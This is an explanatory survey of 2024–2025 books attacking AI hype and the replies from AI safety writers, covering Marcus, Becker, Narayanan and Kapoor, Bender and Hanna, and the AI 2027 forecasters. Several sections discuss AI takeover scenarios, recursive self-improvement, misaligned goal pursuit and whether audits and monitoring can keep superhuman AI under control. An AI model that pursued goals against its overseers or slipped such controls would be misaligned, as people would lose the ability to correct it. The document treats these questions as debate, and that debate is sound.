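# The Books Against AI Hype, 2024 to 2025, and the Replies from AI Safety Writers

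## The books, their authors and the dispute they entered

Between September 2024 and May 2025, seven widely read books came out about artificial intelligence and the companies that sell it. Five attack AI hype, meaning claims about what AI can do, or soon will do, that go beyond the evidence. Most of the five also treat warnings of human extinction as part of the hype. Writers who take those warnings seriously replied in reviews, essays and forum posts, and the argument is still going at the end of 2026.

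### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, in late November 2022. A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. In *Taming Silicon Valley*, one of the seven books, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes that ChatGPT had 100 million users within months and that the industry lost its caution after that success. As evidence, he compares Microsoft's conduct before and after. In 2016 the company withdrew a chatbot called Tay less than a day after release because it had begun repeating Nazi slogans. When its new chatbot told a *New York Times* writer in February 2023 that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, Microsoft made some small changes and carried on.

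Two public statements followed that year. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* quotes the letter's question of whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". In May several hundred public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Much of the suspicion in the books comes from the fact that the people warning about the technology were also building it and continued to do so.

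In this debate, existential risk means the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Those who worry about it mainly fear systems that did not exist in 2023. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that can do most or all mental work as well as people can, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Well before ChatGPT, in 2014, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell warned of machines that could out-invent researchers and outwit political leaders, as Brookings notes.

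Much of the money and many of the people behind this research came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Others came from the related rationalist community, which formed online around questions of reasoning and AI. Many in both groups hold some form of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Their opponents often call them doomers, a usually unfriendly label for anyone who thinks advanced AI may destroy humanity. The label covers a wide range of opinion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Boosters expect abundance from advanced AI and want it built fast. The article *Can Humanity Survive AI* presents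 the investor Marc Andreessen as a typical booster, who agrees that AGI is possible and mainly fears that regulators will stifle it.

A third group had worked for years on harms that AI was already causing: biased decisions, badly paid data work and surveillance. Timnit Gebru, Abeba Birhane and the linguist Emily Bender belong to this group, many of whom thought that talk of extinction drew attention and money away from people AI was already hurting. The quarrel was sometimes crude. In his 2023 essay *p(doom)*, Marcus reports that a computer scientist told him climate change is real and AI risk is not. Safety writers, who take existential risk from AI seriously, often answer with their own climate analogy, that nobody thinks work on long-term warming dangerously distracts from air pollution. The analogy shows that two concerns can coexist, but the dispute is over whether these two did in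 ministries and foundations with limited time and budgets.

### Seven books in nine months

| Book | Author | Profession | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Supremacy* | Parmy Olson | Journalist | September 2024 |
| *Taming Silicon Valley* | Gary Marcus | Cognitive scientist | September 2024 |
| *AI Snake Oil* | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Computer scientists | September 2024 |
| *More Everything Forever* | Adam Becker | Science journalist, trained as an astrophysicist | April 2025 |
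| *The AI Con* | Emily Bender and Alex Hanna | Linguist and sociologist | May 2025 |
| *Empire of AI* | Karen Hao | Journalist | May 2025 |
| *The Optimist* | Keach Hagey | Journalist | May 2025 |

Marcus's book came out on 17 September according to Hendrix's (2024) Tech Policy Press interview, *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, but Kirkus Reviews' *Taming Silicon Valley* lists it a week later. Olson and Hagey wrote reported histories of OpenAI and the people around it, and neither book is mainly an attack on hype. Marcus's and Becker's books are, but they take quite different views of the safety writers.

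### Marcus: unreliable machines and real risks

Marcus is an emeritus professor at New York University who founded an AI company and sold it to Uber. In May 2023 he testified before the US Senate beside Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He says he loves AI and wants it to succeed, but complains that the industry has bet everything on the wrong kind.

Marcus explained the technical case to Hendrix. A language model breaks its training text into small pieces and reassembles them into statistically likely sequences. It keeps no record of where a piece came from, so it cannot cite its sources, and it has no store of facts to check a sentence against. The result is fluent falsehoods, which the field calls hallucinations. His example is Galactica, a model from Meta, which wrote that Elon Musk had been in a fatal car crash in March 2018. Musk was in the news every day afterwards, so a system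 able to weigh evidence would have caught the error.

Marcus borrowed the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, automatic thought and slow, deliberate reasoning, and thought that language models had only the quick kind. He illustrated this with an old puzzle about ferrying a goat and a cabbage across a river. Chatbots solved the standard version, which appears all over the internet. But when one was asked a simpler question, how a man and a woman with a boat should cross, it said the man should row over, leave the boat, swim back, and somehow recover the boat to fetch the woman. Marcus thought more data and chips would not fix this. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks, which learn well from data, with the older symbolic AI, which uses explicit facts and rules and is better at reasoning. The river puzzle was a fair test of chatbots in 2024, but it doesn't show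 what the models of 2026 can do.

His political case rests partly on the technical one. If the product is unreliable, then the companies are collecting money and influence on a promise, while everybody else pays for the misinformation, the fraud and the copied artwork. DataEthics.eu's *Gary Marcus’ New Book “Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) lists the eleven demands he makes in response:

- data rights
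- privacy
- transparency
- liability
- AI literacy
- independent oversight
- oversight in several layers
- incentives for good AI
- agile governance, with a dedicated AI agency
- international governance
- research into trustworthy AI

Marcus cares most about the agency. He told Hendrix that senators do not study the trial data for each new drug because the Food and Drug Administration has the staff and expertise to do it, and that AI changes faster than drugs do. He also wants government to fund the approaches that investors ignore, and he asks readers to boycott generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) until its makers pay the artists and writers whose work they use. Reviewers disagreed about these proposals. Kirkus Reviews gave the book a starred review. Michael Rosen, in *AI in the Crosshairs*, thinks industry associations could set enforceable rules better than any national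 or international body, and wishes Marcus had been as humble about policy as he is about the science.

Marcus can at first look like an ordinary debunker of extinction claims. In *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate*, a chapter that *Fortune* printed, Marcus (2024) treats talk of imminent doom as a sales trope. He argues that such talk makes the product sound smarter than it is, lifts share prices, and draws attention away from problems the companies cannot fix. He points out that none of the technology leaders who signed the 2023 statement appears to have slowed down.

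Yet in the introduction to the same book, Marcus asks whether AI will kill us or save us and replies that "nobody knows". His worst case includes accidental war and failing power grids. He had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, and he explained why in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*. He argued that a system need not be brilliant to be dangerous, because the danger depends on how much power people give it, and a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. He called his near-term worry "mediocre AI", meaning unreliable software with wide access to other systems. He refused to rank it against the long-term worry, writing that "it's not an either/or situation".

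Marcus distinguishes extinction from catastrophe, by which he means an event that kills perhaps one percent of humanity or more. He considers catastrophe far more likely than extinction because people are resourceful and live all over the globe. But he has no patience with people who laugh at these risks. When Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that humans would always set the agenda for their machines, Marcus replied that LeCun had assumed his conclusion, since wanting to build AI that stays under control doesn't mean engineers can do it.

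Marcus's position is not entirely consistent. In the 2024 book he criticizes the companies for not describing any plausible route to doom any time soon. A year earlier he had written that a failure to imagine a route proves little, since people had also failed to imagine aircraft and nuclear weapons. He would probably reconcile the two passages by stressing "any time soon". In May 2025 he still thought extinction vanishingly unlikely, but later that year he announced a higher estimate in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically* ("p(doom)" is a half-joking name for the probability that AI wipes us out). In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, he wrote of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that predicts this outcome: "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." He still denies that language models are AGI. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he repeats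 his 2023 comparison of them to a chance for society to rehearse for something harder to control. A reader can therefore accept nearly everything Marcus writes about hype and still want more safety research.

### Becker: a creed for billionaires

Becker criticises the whole vision of the future that includes AI doom. Book Marks summarises that vision as one where trillions of people live in space, functionally immortal and served by superintelligent machines. Becker thinks the science behind it is bad. He also thinks the vision survives because it suits very rich men, who can claim their companies will save humanity and leave out present-day politics.

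Becker's training shows most in the chapter on space. Settlers on Mars would face radiation and toxic soil, and he writes that the planet "would make Antarctica look like Tahiti". He concludes that a large city there is probably impossible and writes, "We aren't leaving the Earth." *More Everything Forever* (2025), The Space Review's review of the book, accepts the hardships but rejects the conclusion. It argues that Becker confuses what engineers cannot do now with what they can never do, like someone in 1925 ruling out a modern fighter jet. It also points out that he wrongly blames the stalled plans for orbiting colonies on the failure of the mass driver, an electromagnetic launcher that nobody ever built at scale. The fighter jet comparison is a good objection to the claim that people will never leave Earth, but it gives much less support to anyone who expects a Martian city in this century.

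Becker also criticizes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects technology to accelerate without limit and cites Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. According to Dave Karpf in *Book Review*, Becker answers that the acceleration is an illusion, because we remember recent inventions in detail and old ones hardly at all. He adds that every exponential trend ends. He is right about that, but a trend that must end may still run well past human ability first, and only evidence about AI itself can show whether this one will.

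Longtermism gets the most careful treatment. Longtermists multiply the size of a possible future by the chance of securing it, and Becker attacks one estimate of that size, 10⁵² people. If a project raises the chance of that future by one in 10⁴², it saves ten billion lives in expectation, ten times as many as rescuing a billion people alive today. If the guess is one in 10⁴⁴ instead, the project saves only a hundred million, and rescuing the billion is better. The moral conclusion depends on which guess is used, and no observation could tell the two apart.

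Becker takes a second objection from the philosopher David Thorstad, that the sums are so large only if humanity passes through a uniquely dangerous period and is then nearly safe for a very long time. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, the philosopher Toby Ord's figure for the next hundred years, our species could expect to last about six more centuries. Thorstad sees no evidence for the long safe period and doubts that an obedient AGI could guarantee it. On AI doom itself, Becker draws on the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's criticism that the surveys safety writers cite don't define AGI or sample experts representatively.

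Becker's one concrete proposal is to cap personal wealth at $500 million, so that billionaires can no longer sustain fringe philosophies. Karpf, a political scientist, loved the book. One reviewer excerpted on Book Marks liked it more than the average reviewer did, but still wondered whether Becker goes too far, since most technologists are less blinkered than the ones he describes.

Defenders of effective altruism replied that Becker was repeating the usual critique from the left, that the movement should stop taking billionaires' money, drop speculation about the future and take up egalitarian politics. They said this gives little reason for anyone who doesn't already share those commitments to be persuaded. They complained that Becker barely mentions the movement's work on malaria and global poverty, or how much of their incomes its leading philosophers give away. Becker also claims that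 Ord and William MacAskill, a fellow philosopher and longtermist, are out of step with mainstream science on the dangers of climate change. When the defenders checked his notes for the sources behind this claim, they found a philosopher's book review and an article by Émile Torres, a committed critic of longtermism.

That last point is sound, but it is the only one where the reply answers Becker on the science. The reply partly agrees with him about tiny probabilities, and says only that such problems come with utilitarian premises. It sets aside the physics of space settlement and the prospects for AGI as a digression, and it offers no evidence that the risk will ever fall to nearly nothing. Most of his scientific objections therefore go unanswered. Becker's claim about motives is weaker. Billionaires may well like a doctrine because it flatters them, but that has no bearing on whether advanced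 AI is dangerous. One can also fear losing control of it in the next twenty years without caring about 10⁵² future people.

The three books at the centre of the dispute differ over how much AI is worth. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between kinds of AI and find that some of them work. Bender and Hanna regard "AI" as a marketing term and the warnings of doom as more marketing. Hao is mainly concerned with who controls the industry and who bears the burden of its growth. The remedy depends on whether AI is partly useful, mostly a fraud, or powerful and badly owned. Marcus and Becker have a similar disagreement. Marcus thinks a better AI could transform medicine and science, while Becker wants his readers to stop waiting for machines to rescue them.

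## Narayanan and Kapoor: some AI does not work, and the rest is normal technology

Arvind Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton, where Sayash Kapoor was a doctoral student when their book came out. In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) ask readers to imagine a world where the only word for any form of transport is "vehicle". People there argue furiously about whether vehicles harm the environment, without noticing that one side means bikes and the other means trucks. Narayanan and Kapoor think arguments about AI go wrong in the same way, so they judge each kind of AI separately.

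Narayanan and Kapoor's main distinction is between predictive AI and generative AI. Predictive AI is software used to make decisions about individuals by forecasting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will skip a court date or a student will drop out. They think most predictive AI works badly and probably always will. They use generative AI enthusiastically themselves. They use "AI snake oil" to mean products that do not work and perhaps cannot. They also object to some AI that works well, such as face recognition for mass surveillance.

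### Predicting what people will do

One of their main examples is a competition that Matt Salganik, who often works with Narayanan, ran with colleagues. Using records from the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes, including a child's grades, the household's material hardship and whether the main caregiver would take part in job training. Such predictions are usually scored by R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for. Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average for everyone scores 0. The best models scored about 0.2 on grades and hardship and about 0.05 on the other four outcomes, which was only slightly better than a simple benchmark model.

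Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that better software will greatly improve predictions about individual lives, the success of books and films, or pandemics. They argue that the steady progress in weather forecasting won't carry over to these subjects. In later work they write of "irreducible error", which remains because the events themselves are partly random.

In *Narayanan and Kapoor's AI Snake Oil*, the economics blogger Jason Collins (2026) thinks they understate the value of the result. Under certain assumptions, the correlation between prediction and outcome is the square root of R², so an R² of 0.2 means a correlation of about 0.45. Suppose a school can help only a tenth of its students and wants to reach the neediest tenth. Picking at random would find 10 percent of that group, and using the model would find nearly 30 percent. Or if marks average 65 with a standard deviation of 15, the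 tenth of students whom the model ranks highest would average about 77, because their predictions average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.75 × 0.45 × 15 is just under 12.

The same calculation with an R² of 0.05 gives a correlation of about 0.22, and the school would find about 18 percent of the neediest tenth. That figure probably understates how well those models would do by a little, because three of the four outcomes were yes-or-no events, where R² tends to be low even when a model ranks people fairly well.

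Collins is right that a weak prediction can be worth having. If the decision is who gets extra tutoring, a mistake does little harm. But the model would still miss about seven in ten of the neediest students, and that error rate is hard to defend when the decision is who goes to jail.

Courts do use one such tool, COMPAS, a private algorithm that draws on 137 questions to predict whether defendants will appear in court or be arrested again. When one of two people would go on to be arrested and the other would not, COMPAS rated the first as riskier 64 percent of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor call this only slightly better than a coin flip, and Collins finds the comparison ridiculous for a tool that is right in almost two cases out of three. Their better argument is that COMPAS does no better than a formula using only age and prior offenses, or than people with no expertise, so its buyers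 are paying for complexity that adds nothing. Collins accepts this but complains that Narayanan and Kapoor never recommend the simple formula, which is free and open to inspection.

He also thinks they mishandle the charge of racial bias. The news organization ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Collins replies that this is bound to happen when a tool is equally precise for two groups with different rearrest rates. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group will be rearrested, and 20 of 100 in another. A tool catches 60 percent of the future rearrests in each group, and 60 percent of the people it flags in each group are rearrested. It will wrongly flag 20 of the 50 people in the first group who are not rearrested, or 40 percent, but only 8 of the 80 in the second, or 10 percent. A court therefore has to choose which kind of fairness it wants.

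*Nature*, Bloomberg and *Forbes* put the book on their lists for 2024, according to AI as Normal Technology's *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online*. A legal scholar writing for Jotwell admired the book but found its title confusing, because it fits only half the book, and suspected that the publisher's marketing department had chosen it. The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point* is angrier about the employers, governments and militaries that buy these systems without much concern for the people subject to them.

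### Why they doubt that AI will kill everyone

Narayanan and Kapoor call AGI a "serious long-term possibility". Many critics of hype would not go that far. Their book's fifth chapter disputes the idea that AGI's arrival would be a sudden break. Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk* quotes the chapter at length.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a ladder of generality. The earliest computing machines did one job, such as tabulating a census. General-purpose computers removed the need to build a new machine for each task, and machine learning removed the need to write new software for each one. With language models, users no longer need a dataset, because they can describe the task in plain English. Nobody knows how many rungs are left, but in 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor thought "we're not very high up on the ladder yet".

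They treat self-improvement the same way. Safety writers worry that an AI as good as a human researcher could build a better AI, which could build a better one still. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that programmers have been automating their own work ever since compilers replaced writing binary code by hand. They also expect the higher rungs to need knowledge that isn't written down. People learn how drugs and tax policies work by trying them on other people, which takes time however clever the researcher is.

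This is a fair account of the past, but it can't tell us how soon the next rungs will be reached. People also still made every important research decision when they used compilers. If AI takes over those decisions too, the precedent is weaker.

The chapter also challenges a standard thought experiment, in which a machine told to make paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a system capable enough to take over the world would pursue a goal so senselessly. Safety writers usually reply that a machine could understand perfectly well what people meant and still not care. They don't dispute that a more capable machine would understand people better.

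Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that humans are powerful mainly because of technology, and that AI is more technology. They see no reason why an AI acting alone should outmatch people who also have AI. They give the example of software flaws, which both hackers and defenders have had automated tools for finding for years, and on balance security improved. So they would rather protect specific targets than try to make every model safe. For example, regulating the lab components needed to make a virus helps against terrorists and careless labs whether or not AI is involved. These arguments assume that the AI people use to defend themselves is reliable, but if most defenders rely on a few similar models, those models could share a flaw.

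Collins thinks these arguments are weaker than the rest of the book, though he adds that the authors have developed them a lot since.

### Normal technology

Most of that development came in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they allow for enormous change. They see AI as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they reject the picture of it as a separate species with a will of its own.

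Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages: inventing new methods, such as language models; building products with them, which companies do; and using those products, which people and firms must decide to do. Each stage has its own speed limit. AI changes the economy only when it spreads through ordinary organizations, which they expect to take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of predictive AI to make decisions about individuals and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They think safety is a large part of the reason newer methods weren't used. A tool from the health-records company Epic for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Generative AI has spread faster, and 40 percent of American adults had used it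 by August 2024. But most of them used it rarely, and it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

They also compare driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Both improve with practice, but the cars took more than two decades because a mistake on a public road can kill someone, so each round of practice could be only slightly bigger than the last.

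Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who worry about superintelligence should focus on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. They say society can limit how much power it gives a machine, and they recommend audits, monitoring and restricted access. They also favor policies that promote resilience, meaning that institutions should be able to absorb harms that nobody can fully prevent or foresee. Against phishing, for instance, they would improve email filters and train staff, because a model that refused to write persuasive emails would also be useless for honest work. They consider AI takeover a speculative risk, meaning that it is still unclear whether its true probability is zero, and they don't think anyone's estimate of that probability is solid enough to guide policy.

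*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reduces the thesis to the claim that a long causal chain lies between a more capable system and its effects on society, which gives people many chances to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor think this holds even if AI learns to improve itself. They call the claim very weak, and for most technologies it is. But they draw a strong conclusion from it, that "we don't have to fret as much" about how fast capabilities improve.

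### The reply from the authors of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, came out in the same month as the essay. It is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and superintelligence soon follows. The same forecasters answered the essay point by point in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

They argue first that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. Another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Workers often used AI against company policy. Nobody had to install anything or train the staff, since an AI that people can talk to fits into a job much as a human assistant does.

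The two sides are partly measuring different kinds of AI use. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the decision, whereas a hospital that lets software decide has handed over some authority. Use like the doctor's can spread in months, while handing over decisions takes decades.

The forecasters' point about the AI companies is harder to answer. These companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and can use a new model the day it is ready. If AI speeds up AI research, it will do so there before any hospital or court has bought the new model. The forecasters think this feedback loop will produce systems so capable that arguments based on today's limits won't apply.

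They don't see why learning from the real world must be slow, either. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours of practice. Self-driving cars needed decades because current AI learns inefficiently from data, and that could improve. They also object to the claim that AI will barely beat trained people at forecasting or persuasion. There may well be a ceiling, but it would be an odd coincidence if it were exactly at the level of the best humans.

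The forecasters compare the essay's control measures to ordinary computer security, which works against ordinary attackers but not against a national spy agency. They accept audits and monitoring for AI of roughly human ability, but want something better before AI goes far beyond that. They also reject the category of speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had offered nuclear war as an example of a risk that isn't speculative, but forecasters disagree widely about that too, and the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16 to 40 percent. In early 2020, many people also called a COVID pandemic too speculative to prepare for. The COVID comparison is a little unfair, since there had been pandemics before and there has never been an AI takeover, but being unsure whether a risk is zero is still a poor reason to treat it as zero.

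### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a workshop where several of them had looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. They used "strong AGI" to mean systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper.

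| Date | Joint prediction |
|---|---|
| 2027 or 2028 | AI may beat the best human experts on most existing benchmarks |
| Early 2029 | Strong AGI has probably not arrived, people still do most jobs, and AI cannot discover new science independently |
| End of 2029 | AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website |

Both sides agreed that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that the normal technology view has failed if strong AGI is in wide use within a decade. The forecasters' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

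Both sides agreed that alignment (training AI to act on people's values and intentions) is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They opposed giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems, and they wanted outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. They also said a secret burst of AI self-improvement inside a company could be catastrophic. Narayanan has since withdrawn the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

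### The evidence at the end of 2026

Evidence on capability from the past year has mostly favored the forecasters. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured by the time a skilled person would need. This "time horizon" doubled about every four months on METR's original chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the November 2026 update, which adds much longer tasks, some abilities kept improving exponentially, though Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every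 variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

These are tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR also tested AI on some tasks that require judgment, and according to Newsroom America, its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised. But AI's mathematical results of 2026 already count somewhat against the joint prediction about new science, even if people chose the problems.

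Benchmarks may also overstate how well AI does real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google give to AI. Extrapolating from benchmarks, he got a horizon of 26.7 hours for September's best models at an 80 percent success rate, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes. Part of this gap may come from his method, since he reconstructed the 26.7 hours from models' scores on a separate capability index, and nobody measured it directly. Even so, a gap that large supports what Narayanan and Kapoor have long said about benchmarks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports similarly uneven results from OpenAI, whose agents finished 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75 percent of the tasks in one type of complex coding.

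The spread of AI into practical use looks more like what the essay describes. Waymo sells driverless taxi rides in several American cities, and by the company's own analyses its cars are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But it took Waymo more than a decade to open its first driverless service, in Phoenix, and Understanding AI noted in 2024 that the cars still needed occasional help from remote operators. In December 2025 the company recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. So the technology works, but its makers still have to fix unexpected problems one at a time.

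Software has moved much faster. Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that AI now produces nearly all the code at many companies. He added that these companies still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster, and that the benefit to users is unclear. He expects the same in research, with AI taking over any task that someone can specify and people doing the work between those tasks.

Inside the AI companies, though, capability and diffusion are hard to separate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company's researchers use coding agents all day, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. METR studied Anthropic in October and estimated that AI progress there was running at about twice its earlier rate. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR saw no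 bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. The evidence is difficult to check because Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

That assessment was the main reason the AI Futures Project changed its forecast. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had barely moved their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening so soon had been less than 4 percent. They now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI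 will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. That is a big change to base mostly on one estimate with a wide range and hidden evidence, though several of their simpler extrapolations also give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

Narayanan doesn't accept that automating research tasks leads to an intelligence explosion. But he thinks a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, could upset the balance of control between people and machines, and that regulating such a loop would be better than limiting computing power. This regulation would apply before a system leaves the lab, unlike most of the protections in the essay.

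## Bender and Hanna: AI is a con, and doom is part of the sales pitch

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI into kinds that work and kinds that don't. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), would rather drop the term. In *The AI Con* (2025), they call "AI" a marketing label that companies put on unrelated products when it is profitable to make a machine seem human. They note that nobody sells calculators as AI, even though calculators are far better than people at arithmetic.

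Bender and Hanna prefer to talk about automation and ask what each product automates. Some programs make decisions about people, such as who gets bail or a loan. Others classify images, recommend films, turn speech into text, or generate new text and pictures. Calling them all "AI" makes each look cleverer than it is. Someone who has enjoyed talking to a chatbot may be more willing to let software decide who gets social benefits, though the two programs may have almost nothing in common. Narayanan and Kapoor's story about vehicles makes much the same point, but they go on to recommend some kinds of AI, while Bender and Hanna call the whole business a con that enriches a few companies.

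Chatbots are the most important part of the con because people can hardly help imagining a mind behind fluent language. This idea goes back to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models could be too big. A stochastic parrot strings words together by probability, without understanding what they mean. In *Sharp on Industry, Thin on Science* (2025), the physicist Suvrat Raju illustrates Bender's argument with the word "cat". A program trained only on text can learn that "cat" is a noun and often appears near "furry", but it has no access to actual cats, so Bender thinks it has learned the form of the language without the meaning.

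Bender and Hanna care about the label because of what employers and governments do with it. They expect companies to take the work of artists and writers without paying, turn steady careers into gig work, and sell cheap imitations of services that people used to provide. They also expect governments to cut staff in the same way. They don't expect AI to replace most workers, but they think it will make their jobs "a lot shittier".

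The book's mocking tone comes from a podcast. In April 2022, Bender and Hanna were discussing with two colleagues how to answer very long pieces of hype. One colleague, Margaret Mitchell, suggested copying *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television show whose characters heckle bad science fiction films. That August, Bender and Hanna began a livestream in which they took apart an essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. They had planned for an hour but needed several sessions, and the streams became the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*.

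### The case against doomers and boosters

The book opens at a Senate forum in late 2023, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked his guests for their p(doom). The answers ran from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna think no data supports these numbers and that the notation only makes them look scientific. They contrast the numbers with people whom automation had already hurt. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters in 2020 because a face recognition search had wrongly matched his license photo to footage of a thief. Three years later, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours after another false match. Bender and Hanna call the language of p(doom) "a ruse" that makes the builders of AI look almost godlike and keeps everyone else from noticing such cases. They allow that some people selling AI believe their own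 marketing.

The full argument comes in their sixth chapter. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *"The AI Con" Con*, quotes its main steps before attacking them.

Bender and Hanna argue that warnings of doom promote AI as much as promises of paradise do, because doomers and boosters both assume that powerful machines are coming. (Hao describes a similar shared belief in *Empire of AI*.) The two camps disagree only about what happens next. Doomers expect the machines to become "sentient" enough to want things that conflict with what people want, while boosters expect them to bring abundance.

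They reject alignment research for the same reason. They think anyone who asks how to give a powerful AI the right values has already accepted that "AI development is inevitable". They give four reasons for not accepting this. What companies now sell as AI doesn't work for or help most people on earth. AI has no precise definition. Seventy years of research have produced no solid evidence of progress toward this undefined goal. And mass automation isn't socially desirable.

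Finally, they say longtermism originated in the British and American eugenics movement, citing Julian Huxley, a eugenicist who coined the word "transhumanism". They also accuse longtermists of discounting suffering today, most of it in poor countries, for the sake of trillions of future people in space. Bender and Hanna mostly attack longtermism's origins and priorities, whereas Becker had attacked the arithmetic behind it.

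Bentham's Bulldog answers that AI doesn't need to be conscious to be dangerous, because companies are training it to carry out long plans, and a program that steers toward a goal can do damage without feeling anything. Bentham's Bulldog also rejects the charge that safety writers treat the technology as inevitable, since a country can plan for bioweapons without thinking that anyone is bound to build them. This reply is right. Many safety writers want to stop the technology altogether, and the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause would make little sense if its signers thought nothing could halt development. The charge fits the companies better, since they usually defend building something they call dangerous by saying that a less careful rival would build it otherwise.

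The eugenics argument is the weakest in the chapter. Bentham's Bulldog points out that the book's title would be no worse if a eugenicist had coined the word "con". Like Becker's critics, the blogger cites the charities that effective altruists fund, which save about 50,000 lives a year, mostly in poor countries. That is a good answer to the claim that the movement ignores the poor, but it doesn't settle whether the money the movement spends on AI would do more good in those countries.

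Bentham's Bulldog also responds to the point about definitions, saying that nobody escapes a murder charge because philosophers can't agree on what murder is. A vague term does make forecasts hard to check, but people can define it more precisely, as Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI 2027 forecasters did for strong AGI. Bender and Hanna have a stronger argument when they say that extinction is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. Bentham's Bulldog replies that it isn't extraordinary to think very intelligent machines could pose serious threats. But that is a much weaker claim than human extinction, and someone could easily accept it and still doubt that AI will cause extinction.

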